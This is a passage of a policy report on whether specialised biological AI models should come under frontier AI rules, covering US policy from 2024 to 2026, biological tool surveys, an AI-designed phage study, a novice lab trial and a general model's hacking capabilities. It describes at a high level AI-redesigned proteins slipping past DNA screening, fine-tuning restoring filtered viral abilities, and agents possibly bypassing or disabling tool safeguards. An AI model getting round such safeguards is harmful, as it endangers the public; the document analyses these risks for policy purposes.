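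The move to general-purpose AI has probably had more effect on how governments understand the subject, because many officials will read only the executive summaries and key findings, which describe the risks as those of general-purpose AI. The details about which protein models count as general are in footnotes and introductions.

### Why the scope changed

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which came out of an expert workshop in July 2024, gives the fullest outside account of the safety report's scope. Some of its 24 authors also worked on the safety report, including Kwan Yee Ng, a writer of the interim edition, and Claire Dennis, who is listed in the secretariat of the 2025 edition.

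They wrote that the scope had been "kept intentionally narrow", which they considered a reasonable compromise for a new and urgent project. A wider scope would have slowed the work and given governments more to disagree about. Britain and the United States might also have worried that other subjects would dilute the discussion of risk. But a narrow scope could frustrate countries that were more concerned about missing out on AI, including China, France and many poorer countries. The Irish member of the advisory panel had already complained that the interim edition's tone was "excessively negative".

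Pouget and colleagues recommended two separate reports: a broad one from the United Nations, written with governments over several years, and a quicker annual one by independent scientists on advanced AI. A similar arrangement followed. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly set up its scientific panel on 26 August 2025 to report every year on the opportunities and risks of AI. Six months later, Bengio cited the panel as a reason for narrowing the safety report.

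This is good evidence about why the organisers left out most everyday AI. Pouget and colleagues give recommendation algorithms and facial recognition as examples of omitted systems. Both already affect many people, and a broad UN report is a natural place to cover them. It is a less obvious place to cover a specialised model that could help someone make a weapon, because that danger needs to be assessed as quickly and in as much technical depth as the dangers of chatbots.

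No summit organiser appears to have publicly explained why the Bletchley clause on dangerous narrow AI did not return in Seoul, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that nobody made a new decision to drop it. The British government had always limited the term "frontier AI" to general-purpose models, and the commission for the safety report used the term the day after the Declaration. At Seoul, the signatories of the Commitments were mostly companies that build general models. On this account, the Bletchley clause was an exception, and the later texts returned to the usual British meaning.

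The wider definition of general-purpose AI may also have made a separate category for narrow AI seem less necessary, at least to the scientists. If AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 already count as general-purpose models, the report can cover the most powerful biological AI without a clause for narrow systems. But small single-purpose programs, like the one that Urbina and colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules, are narrow under every edition's definition, and the Commitments do not cover them either.

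## US policy on biological models from 2024 to 2026

President Biden's reporting threshold for biological models lasted less than 15 months. While it was in force, the Commerce Department promised a survey of these models, its AI safety institute asked experts how to make them safer, and a group of senators proposed licences for the largest. President Trump revoked the executive order that set the threshold in January 2025, before any of this led to a new rule. Since then, federal policy on AI and biology has focused on checking orders for synthetic DNA, and the new state laws on frontier AI cover only general models.

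### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have turned its one-off survey of AI developers into regular reporting. According to the Federal Register, anyone planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations in the next six months would have to notify the Bureau every quarter. The Bureau would then send questions about the model's security, ownership and test results, and the developer would have 30 days to answer.

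The Bureau had left the biological threshold to a separate survey, so the rule would have required a developer to report a protein model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. ESM3, the largest protein model of 2024, used about a hundredth of that.

The Bureau proposed raising the order's minimum networking speed for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but it suggested no new figure for biological models.

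The rule's definition of a company would have suited biology better than the order's wording did. The order required "companies" to report their models, which seemed to leave out universities. The Bureau defined a company as any organised group of people and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. If it had used the same definition there, a university laboratory with a large enough protein model would have had to respond to the biological survey.

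There is no public sign that the Bureau sent out the biological survey. It also did not finalise the main rule, which AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists as a proposal.

### The request for information on chemical and biological models

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, took a much wider view of specialised models. In October 2024 it asked scientists, companies and others how to develop and use "chem-bio AI models" responsibly. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defines these as models that can help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions.

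This definition has no compute threshold and does not depend on how general a model is. Its examples include foundation models trained on chemical or biological data, protein design tools and automated laboratory platforms. It covers RFdiffusion and the drug-discovery program that Urbina and colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules, neither of which met the order's biological threshold.

The institute probably thought of language models and specialised chem-bio models as different, because it asked separately about the risks when one uses the other. Taken literally, though, the definition could also include a chatbot, since GPT-4 can help someone analyse a protein.

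This wide definition worked well for a request for information, which placed no duties on anyone. It would have made a poor reporting rule because it covers a great deal of ordinary academic software.

The institute asked whether tests designed for other AI models, such as red-teaming, would work on chem-bio models, and whether one test could work for several kinds of model. It asked which datasets could make a model more harmful through fine-tuning. It also asked about several models running a laboratory without human intervention, and whether chem-bio models would strengthen or weaken the screening of DNA orders.

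Officials were asking these basic questions almost a year after the order had told companies to report the results of their safety tests on large biological models. Companies had no agreed way to test a protein model properly. NIST could cite voluntary commitments on protein design that more than a hundred people had signed, but no government standard.

NIST was also writing voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, which added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. "Dual-use foundation model" is the order's term for a general model with dangerous capabilities, so the guidance does not fit a small protein design tool well.

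Comments on the request closed on 3 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office. The institute does not appear to have published separate guidance for chem-bio models afterwards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The Romney framework

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a different way to include specialised models in April 2024. Under their plan, which appears in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a model had to meet two conditions to count as a frontier model:

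- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations
- it was either general-purpose or intended for use in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The senators' position fell between the two main approaches of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* excluded narrow models even if they were dangerous, while Biden's order gave biological models a much lower threshold of their own. The senators included specialised models in four hazardous fields but held them to the same threshold as chatbots.

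The table compares the framework with the order's interim reporting duty, assuming that an American company develops each model. The last three are hypothetical.

| Model | Biden's order | Romney framework |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, 2 × 10²⁰ operations | Not covered | Not covered |
| ESM3, over 10²⁴ | Probably covered | Not covered |
| A protein model, 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered |
| A weather model, 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered |
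| A chatbot, 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered |

The framework would have covered no known biological model. ESM3, released two months later, would have needed nearly a hundred times as much compute to qualify, an amount few university laboratories could have afforded. The senators acknowledged that they had future models in mind, but they did not explain why the compute threshold should be the same for protein models as for chatbots.

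The second condition was better designed because it depends on the field a model is built for, whether or not the developer intends harm. A company building drug-discovery software would meet it even if the company had never thought about poisons. This avoids the main weakness of relying on liability, which works best against developers who meant or foresaw the damage. The condition also covers harmless models in the same fields, but the framework dealt with this at a later stage by allowing low-risk models a more generous licence.

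The licences were much stricter than the order's reporting duty. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model and build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. Before release, the body would evaluate those safeguards and decide how widely the developer could share the model. It might allow a low-risk model to be open-source but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. This control over release was the most relevant part of the plan for biology, where researchers commonly publish their models' weights.

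The senators left open who would do this work. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments.

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They chose the Commerce Department, which would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A press release from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the bill as the first to deal exclusively with extreme national security risks from AI.

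The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ but changed the wording on specialised models. The new wording described models designed to give results about biology or another listed field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. This is wider than "intended to be used for bioengineering". A program that only predicts protein structures, such as AlphaFold, gives results about biology whether or not anyone considers it an engineering tool.

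The bill also applied to any such model that people in the United States could use, wherever its developers were. Biden's order almost certainly did not cover xTrimoPGLM-100B, the Chinese protein model that exceeded the order's biological threshold. Under the bill, the model's origin would not have mattered, but the model would still have needed about 170 times as much compute to be covered.

At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce was to send Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on what models could contribute to weapons or cyberattacks. The Secretary could therefore have proposed a lower threshold for biology, but only Congress could have adopted it.

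The senators' evidence was mostly about general models. The bill's findings cite a 2023 hearing at which witnesses warned that the government might lack the powers to deal with "general purpose frontier artificial intelligence models", but include no equivalent finding about protein or chemistry software. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### The order's revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. The revocation ended the reporting duty and removed the only American threshold written for biological models.

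Trump revoked the order because he objected to it as a whole, as a burden on innovation, and not because of its threshold for biological models. No official appears to have discussed the biological clause separately.

The government also kept the legal authority for the reports, because the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order that delegated its powers to the Commerce Department remained in force. The department could probably still survey developers of biological models, but no president has told it to do so since.

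### DNA synthesis screening and research oversight

The new administration kept the part of Biden's biosecurity policy that dealt with screening orders for synthetic DNA. In screening an order, a supplier can check both the sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. The government had published voluntary screening guidance since 2010, and in April 2024 the White House science office issued the framework for federally funded researchers that Biden had asked for in his executive order.

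Executive Order 14292, which Trump signed on 5 May 2025, gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace that framework. The order required suppliers' screening to be verifiable, and a grant recipient who broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The deadline passed in August without a new framework.

Trump's order also addressed a gap CSET had found in Biden's rule, which did not cover privately funded buyers. It called for a plan to extend screening to work without federal funding, and for proposals to Congress where officials lacked the authority to do this.

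Trump's order was mainly about laboratory research that could make pathogens more dangerous. It also required officials to replace a 2024 policy on such research. That policy, due to take effect the next day, encouraged universities to oversee computer models, including AI, that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. This oversight was voluntary, but the provision was one of the few federal measures aimed at the academic laboratories that build many biological design tools. The order had no similar provision on AI models.

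The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that AI could help people make harmful pathogens, and proposed better screening in response. It called for enforcement because the existing system relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. It also called on suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, so that a customer refused by one company could not just go to another.

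The plan also recommended testing AI, mainly frontier systems, for national security risks. Its proposals for specialised biological models aimed to build more of them. One was to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land, partly to provide training data for future biological foundation models.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which moved federal policy further from asking companies to report large biological models and towards paying for new ones. His order directed the Energy Department to build a computing platform for science, including foundation models for particular fields, and named biotechnology as one of the priorities. The order's general terms on cybersecurity, classified information and the vetting of users could keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, but the order does not appear to require anyone to test the biological models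 for dangerous capabilities.

### Frontier AI laws in the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. The state is still working out how to apply it, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad.

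SB 53 applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad dataset, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Today's protein models fall below the compute threshold. A future protein model above it would probably still not meet the generality requirement, because it could produce only proteins.

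Earlier state bills had no such requirement. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a similar definition. A large enough protein model would have met both definitions. But New York later amended its act to bring it closer to California's enacted law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes both states' laws as applying to foundation models.

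The change had no immediate effect, because no biological model had been trained with close to 10²⁶ operations. It could matter if one reaches that threshold, because a generality test excludes specialised models of any size, while a compute threshold excludes only those below it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that high compute thresholds are common in American bills.

The state laws could still cover a language model fine-tuned on biological data if the original model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original training counts towards the total, and the fine-tuned model would probably still be general enough to be covered.

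### The federal bills of 2026

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but in June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models. The Center for American Progress considers the order a de facto licensing system and says it was a response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Three bills would go further than the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their main powers.

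| Law or bill | Status | Would it cover a specialised biological model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, unless it is a fine-tuned frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | No, with the same exception |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced 23 July 2026, since revised | No, with the same exception |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced, not passed | Unclear, but aimed at advanced AI |
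| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear, but aimed at frontier models |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the clearest definition. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill uses California's three tests for a foundation model and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

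A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review this threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. The aim is to cover only the models that present a catastrophic risk. However, if a protein model trained with 10²⁴ operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

The duties would fall on companies far larger than most biology start-ups or any university laboratory. A developer would have to publish a safety framework only if it had received more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. It would need independent assessments only if it had at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

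Two exceptions in the July text affect the combination of chatbots and specialised tools. Under the first, a company is not responsible for harm that its model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". A chatbot that operates a design tool for a novice surely contributes, so its developer would have to consider this risk. The second exception covers information already public from "a source other than a foundation model". Most biological design tools are not foundation models under the bill's definition, so a company might argue that its chatbot added nothing if a free design tool could have given the same answer. The text does not settle whether something a public tool could produce counts as public information.

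Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

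The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the proposals and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced their plans on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Their draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. CAISI could also require limits on how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

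Some of these powers would be useful for biological models, especially the power to block a release, since nobody can recall published weights. The draft's liability rule would help less, because it makes developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against other people. That fits an AI agent that breaks into a computer, but a protein design tool takes no such actions, and the harm would come from the person using it.

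## Dangerous capabilities in specialised and general models by 2026

Specialised biological models, the main kind of narrow AI that worried governments in 2023, had improved greatly by late 2026. Scientists had used them to design working viruses that infect bacteria, though no published study had produced a new human pathogen this way. The clearest jump in a dangerous capability was in cybersecurity and came from a general-purpose model.

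### Surveys of biological AI tools

In September 2025, RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published an index that rates specialised biological tools by their potential for misuse. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and looked for tools in each. A literature search produced 890 tools, experts suggested 196 and targeted searches added 45, for a total of 1,131. The team shortlisted 367 that might be state of the art, then chose 57 for detailed assessment to cover a variety of tasks and designs. A September 2026 review by Chan and colleagues gives a slightly lower total, 1,107 tools in 76 countries, for what appears to be the same index.

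The team scored each of the 57 tools on its dangerous capabilities and on how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two groups:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, action to be considered | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

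Zakaria recommends urgent testing of the priority tools, so a Red rating marks a tool for closer examination and does not prove that it could help someone make a weapon. The team chose the 57 tools from the most advanced, so the 23 per cent figure does not apply to biological tools in general. The 13 Red tools are about 1 per cent of all the tools the team found, but the thousand or so outside the 57 were not rated.

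Eight of the 13 tools are open source, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. This is partly because the scoring gives easily available tools a higher rating. More worryingly, Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's dangerous capabilities and its accessibility. Developers of the riskier tools were apparently no more careful about releasing them than other developers.

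Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. The researchers collected about 34,000 candidate papers, used language models to select the relevant ones and extract details, and reviewed 72 notable models by hand. Only 3.2 per cent of the models had any documented safeguards. That figure includes the leading general-purpose language models, 95 per cent of which had safeguards. Among the other models, only 1.4 per cent did, or about 17.

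The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers checked every reported safeguard by hand but could not check every paper for ones the software had missed. Many of the models probably need no safeguards, since most of biology has little to do with weapons. But developers rarely seem to have checked whether their models need them. Only 2.5 per cent of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and most of those were general language models.

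Developers shared the code needed to run 58 per cent of the models and published the weights of 23 per cent. Only 3.8 per cent were available solely through an online interface (API), which would let the developer see who was using the model and block users.

Epoch AI also found that about a fifth of the models were fine-tuned versions of existing ones. The most common starting point was Meta's ESM-2, with 58 models built on it. An older protein model can therefore remain important for years as other developers build on it.

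Epoch AI focuses much less on training compute in this survey than in its work on language models. Like Heim and Koessler, it believes data matter more than compute in biology, and it adds that compute might matter even less for misuse.

### Evo 2 and AI-designed viruses

The design tools of 2023 were mostly limited to simple proteins. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, introduced in 2025, works with DNA on the scale of whole genomes. It can predict the effects of mutations and write long new sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives:

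C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 20 times the American reporting threshold for biological models, which was no longer in force when Evo 2 appeared.

Also in 2025, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They built the designs in a laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Zakaria lists this among the recent leaps in capability. A working genome is much harder to design than a single protein because many parts have to function together.

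The result does not show that a designed pandemic is close. The researchers started from a small, well-understood phage. Later work that Chan and colleagues cite found that Evo 2's viable designs stayed close to known sequences and that its longer sequences lacked many features of natural genomes. A dangerous human virus would also need to spread between people and evade their immune systems. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested.

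There is more direct evidence for another of Sandbrink's warnings, that design tools could weaken the screening of DNA orders. Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They reported the problem to the people responsible for the software, and updated versions caught many more. Some studies suggest that the tools still struggle to make a protein that both escapes screening and works, according to Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*

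### Leaving viral data out of training

The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's protein model, tried to make these models safer by removing certain viral data before training. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, so the phage experiment was not a failure of this safeguard.

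The removal weakened both models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests about viruses and that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans. These results suggest that a biological model's dangerous abilities depend heavily on its training data. Two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in what they can do with viruses, but a compute threshold would treat them alike.

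Some of the lost ability can be recovered. Several of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses and found that it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and at identifying SARS-CoV-2 variants that can escape immunity, though Chan and colleagues call the latter ability modest. Others got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins despite the missing data. This matches AISI's finding that the effects of filtering do not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

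Anyone who wants to restore the missing ability to a model with public weights needs suitable data and the skill to retrain it. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore restrict access to the most sensitive new pathogen data and leave the vast majority of biological data open. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from ordinary sequence data alone, and restricting the more specialised data would help less in those cases.

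### The trial with 153 novices

Sandbrink's main worry about language models was that they would lower the barriers for people without training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

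The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a lesson on using language models, but no instructions for the experiments. The main preregistered measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Result | Chatbots and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
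| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, since about 95 per cent of the people who had them failed to finish. It does not show that the chatbots made no difference, because only nine people finished in total, too few for a precise comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

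The trial showed some signs of a modest benefit from chatbots. The chatbot group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people had finished, they chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The advantage in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly.

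Some conditions favoured the novices. They had a fully equipped laboratory, and the chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Sandbrink's doubt that an AI assistant could teach every practical skill.

The main reason for caution is that by December 2026 the models in the trial were well over a year old and several newer generations had replaced them. Some researchers also argue that people overstate the importance of hands-on skill. The trial wasn't designed to measure what AI adds for experts, so it cannot settle whether AI raises the maximum possible harm.

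General models have done much better on computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On a written test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while human virologists averaged 22.1 per cent in their own areas of expertise. The gap between these results and the trial's suggests that physical work was still the harder barrier in 2025, at least for beginners.

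### Claude Mythos Preview and cybersecurity

Hacking has no such physical barrier. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes as a general-purpose language model with frontier cybersecurity capabilities. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

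Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

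It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations reported 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so some of the increase may have come from people searching harder. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

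The rise continued after the review. In June, notable organisations published about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities, more than three times the monthly record before the announcement, according to Epoch AI (2026). Most of this growth is probably good for security, because organisations can fix the flaws they know about, but it also shows how many flaws attackers could have found.

Every major definition of frontier AI from 2023 would have covered Mythos Preview, including those that excluded narrow systems. The advance that alarmed companies and governments came from a general model rather than a specialised hacking program. One likely reason is that software is text, which language models handle well, and a computer can immediately check whether an exploit works. Biology has much less suitable data, and checking a design takes laboratory work.

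The companies also had more control than most developers of biological tools. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, and that openly available models had not yet caught up. One leading open model, GLM 5.2, roughly matched Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, restricting access gives defenders some months to fix their software but does not stop the capability from spreading.

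### General agents using biological tools

The 2023 summit guide warned that general AI might use narrow AI as a tool. In 2025, the introduction to the benchmark *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* noted that nobody had yet systematically studied how well language models could use specialised biological models in research that might be misused.

Lee and colleagues at RAND published a larger test in June 2026. They gave seven leading language models the software to act as agents, then asked which biological tools would suit various jobs. Six of the seven scored above 80 per cent on multiple-choice questions about what the tools do. The models did worse when the question described a realistic project, partly because several refused to help with risky projects.

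The researchers then had the agents operate ESM3 and EVEscape, two tools rated as high priorities in the RAND Europe index. EVEscape predicts which mutations might help a virus escape immunity, which is useful for planning vaccines. The agents that agreed to try could generally run both tools, but most made mistakes in some attempts. Many of these were small errors that an attentive human might have caught, even without knowing the tool. In tests OpenAI ran around 2024, a specially trained version of GPT-4o had succeeded at a task with AlphaFold only 10 per cent of the time, and o1 had never succeeded. The tasks were different, so comparing the results gives only a rough sign of progress.

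Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help them. This suggests an expert might not get much more out of an agent than a beginner at this stage, although the test did not involve real users.

Lee and colleagues tested only the first steps. They did all the work on computers and did not check whether the proteins that ESM3 designed would function. The study therefore supports the claim that agents make specialised tools easier to use, but it is not evidence that a beginner with an agent could produce something dangerous. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 declined most of the work with viruses, which offered some protection, but the open-weight models refused much less often.

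Other experiments have produced physical results. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of language-model agents that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully. In another study, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. Both were legitimate projects in proper laboratories, but they suggest that agents and robots could eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill, the lack of which held back the novices in the 2025 trial.

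The leading AI companies now take seriously the risks of combining AI agents with biological tools. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, excluded specialised models when it defined frontier AI in July 2023, but its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that the two together may create risks "that neither technology presents to the same degree in isolation". Drawing on expert opinion and existing studies, the brief predicts that the combination will both lower the barriers to causing harm and increase how severe that harm could be. It recommends testing the two together.

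The Frontier Model Forum also doubts that safeguards built into individual tools will be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. It adds that agents might rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, an ability AISI began measuring in October 2026.

General models are also starting to do specialised work. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Anthropic does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model, but RFdiffusion, which can design proteins for the same purpose, has been free to download since 2023.

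## Arguments for and against putting narrow systems under frontier rules

Most people in this debate agree that a specialised model could be dangerous, but they disagree about whether rules written for chatbot companies would reduce the danger and how much those rules would hinder science. Frontier rules are duties that governments have imposed or proposed for developers of the most advanced general models. They include testing for dangerous capabilities, reporting to government, protecting weights and, in the strictest proposals, getting a licence. Nearly all the published arguments are about biology.

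### Arguments for including narrow systems

The simplest argument starts from what frontier rules are for:

- Frontier rules exist to prevent severe harm.
- A specialised model could contribute to harm as severe as a general model could.
- The rules should therefore cover both.

Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *AI and biosecurity*, a *Science* article that calls for mandatory testing of some biological models. They point out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect people in medical trials or to handle live Ebola virus safely. They see no reason to rely on them for a model that could help someone create a pandemic virus, especially when academics are under pressure to publish quickly and few model developers are experts in biosecurity.

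The usual reply is that generality affects how likely the harm is, even if it doesn't affect how bad it could be. A leading chatbot has far more users than a protein design tool and is more likely to have abilities its developer doesn't know about. Some precautions used for chatbots also don't work for specialised models. Chan and colleagues point out that protein models work with biological sequences and cannot infer what a user intends, so developers cannot train them to refuse harmful requests. The argument therefore justifies some oversight of dangerous specialised models, but it might need to be quite different from the oversight of general ones.

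Another argument for including narrow systems is that if a law covers only general models, and no other law requires anyone to examine specialised tools, hazardous ones will reach the public unexamined. GovAI warns that policies designed for chatbots may do little about biological tools, some of which could make deadlier attacks possible. The British government answered that existing regulators could deal with most narrow systems, but none of them appears able to stop the release of a biological design tool.

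A better answer is that the gap matters only if the tools give an attacker something new. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether an openly released model adds anything to published sequences and ordinary search tools. In November 2023, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues wrote in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that there was no public record of anyone using such a tool to cause harm. Even Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect the biological models of 2024 to pose substantial risks. They wanted rules anyway because they thought the ingredients for a dangerous model already existed or soon would. The gap is therefore a good reason to start examining specialised models, but a weaker reason to impose heavy duties on all of them now.

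The third argument is that nobody can undo an open release, so any safety check has to happen before it. Carter and Butchello (2026) make this point in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

Developers can quickly lose control over how a model is used once they publish its weights. The developers of Evo, the genome model that preceded Evo 2, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data and then published the weights. Within weeks, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses came from a benign family, but Evo's developers could not have prevented someone from choosing a more dangerous one.

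Defenders of open release reply that secrecy also does harm, because other scientists need the weights to reproduce results, find mistakes and build better tools. Sandbrink, who supports some controls, warned in 2023 that giving only certain groups access to powerful AI could worsen inequality. It also matters little that a release can't be undone if the model is harmless, as most biology models are. Carter and Butchello accept this and would leave the lowest-risk tools completely open. Still, the irreversibility argument seems the strongest of the three, because even a small chance of a serious mistake deserves attention when nobody can correct it.

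### Training compute as a measure of hazard

A few weeks after President Biden's executive order, Moulange and colleagues made the original case against treating design tools like frontier models. They first argued that a threshold for training compute, which governments use to find risky general models, would miss most design tools because they need so little compute.

Moulange and colleagues gave the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular program that predicts protein structures. It has 130 million parameters, and its developers trained it for four weeks on eight chips. They estimated that this training took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations and would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices, compared with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. The order's threshold for biological models was 10²³ operations, about 270 times as many as RoseTTAFold used. A threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would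 also have included much ordinary academic software.

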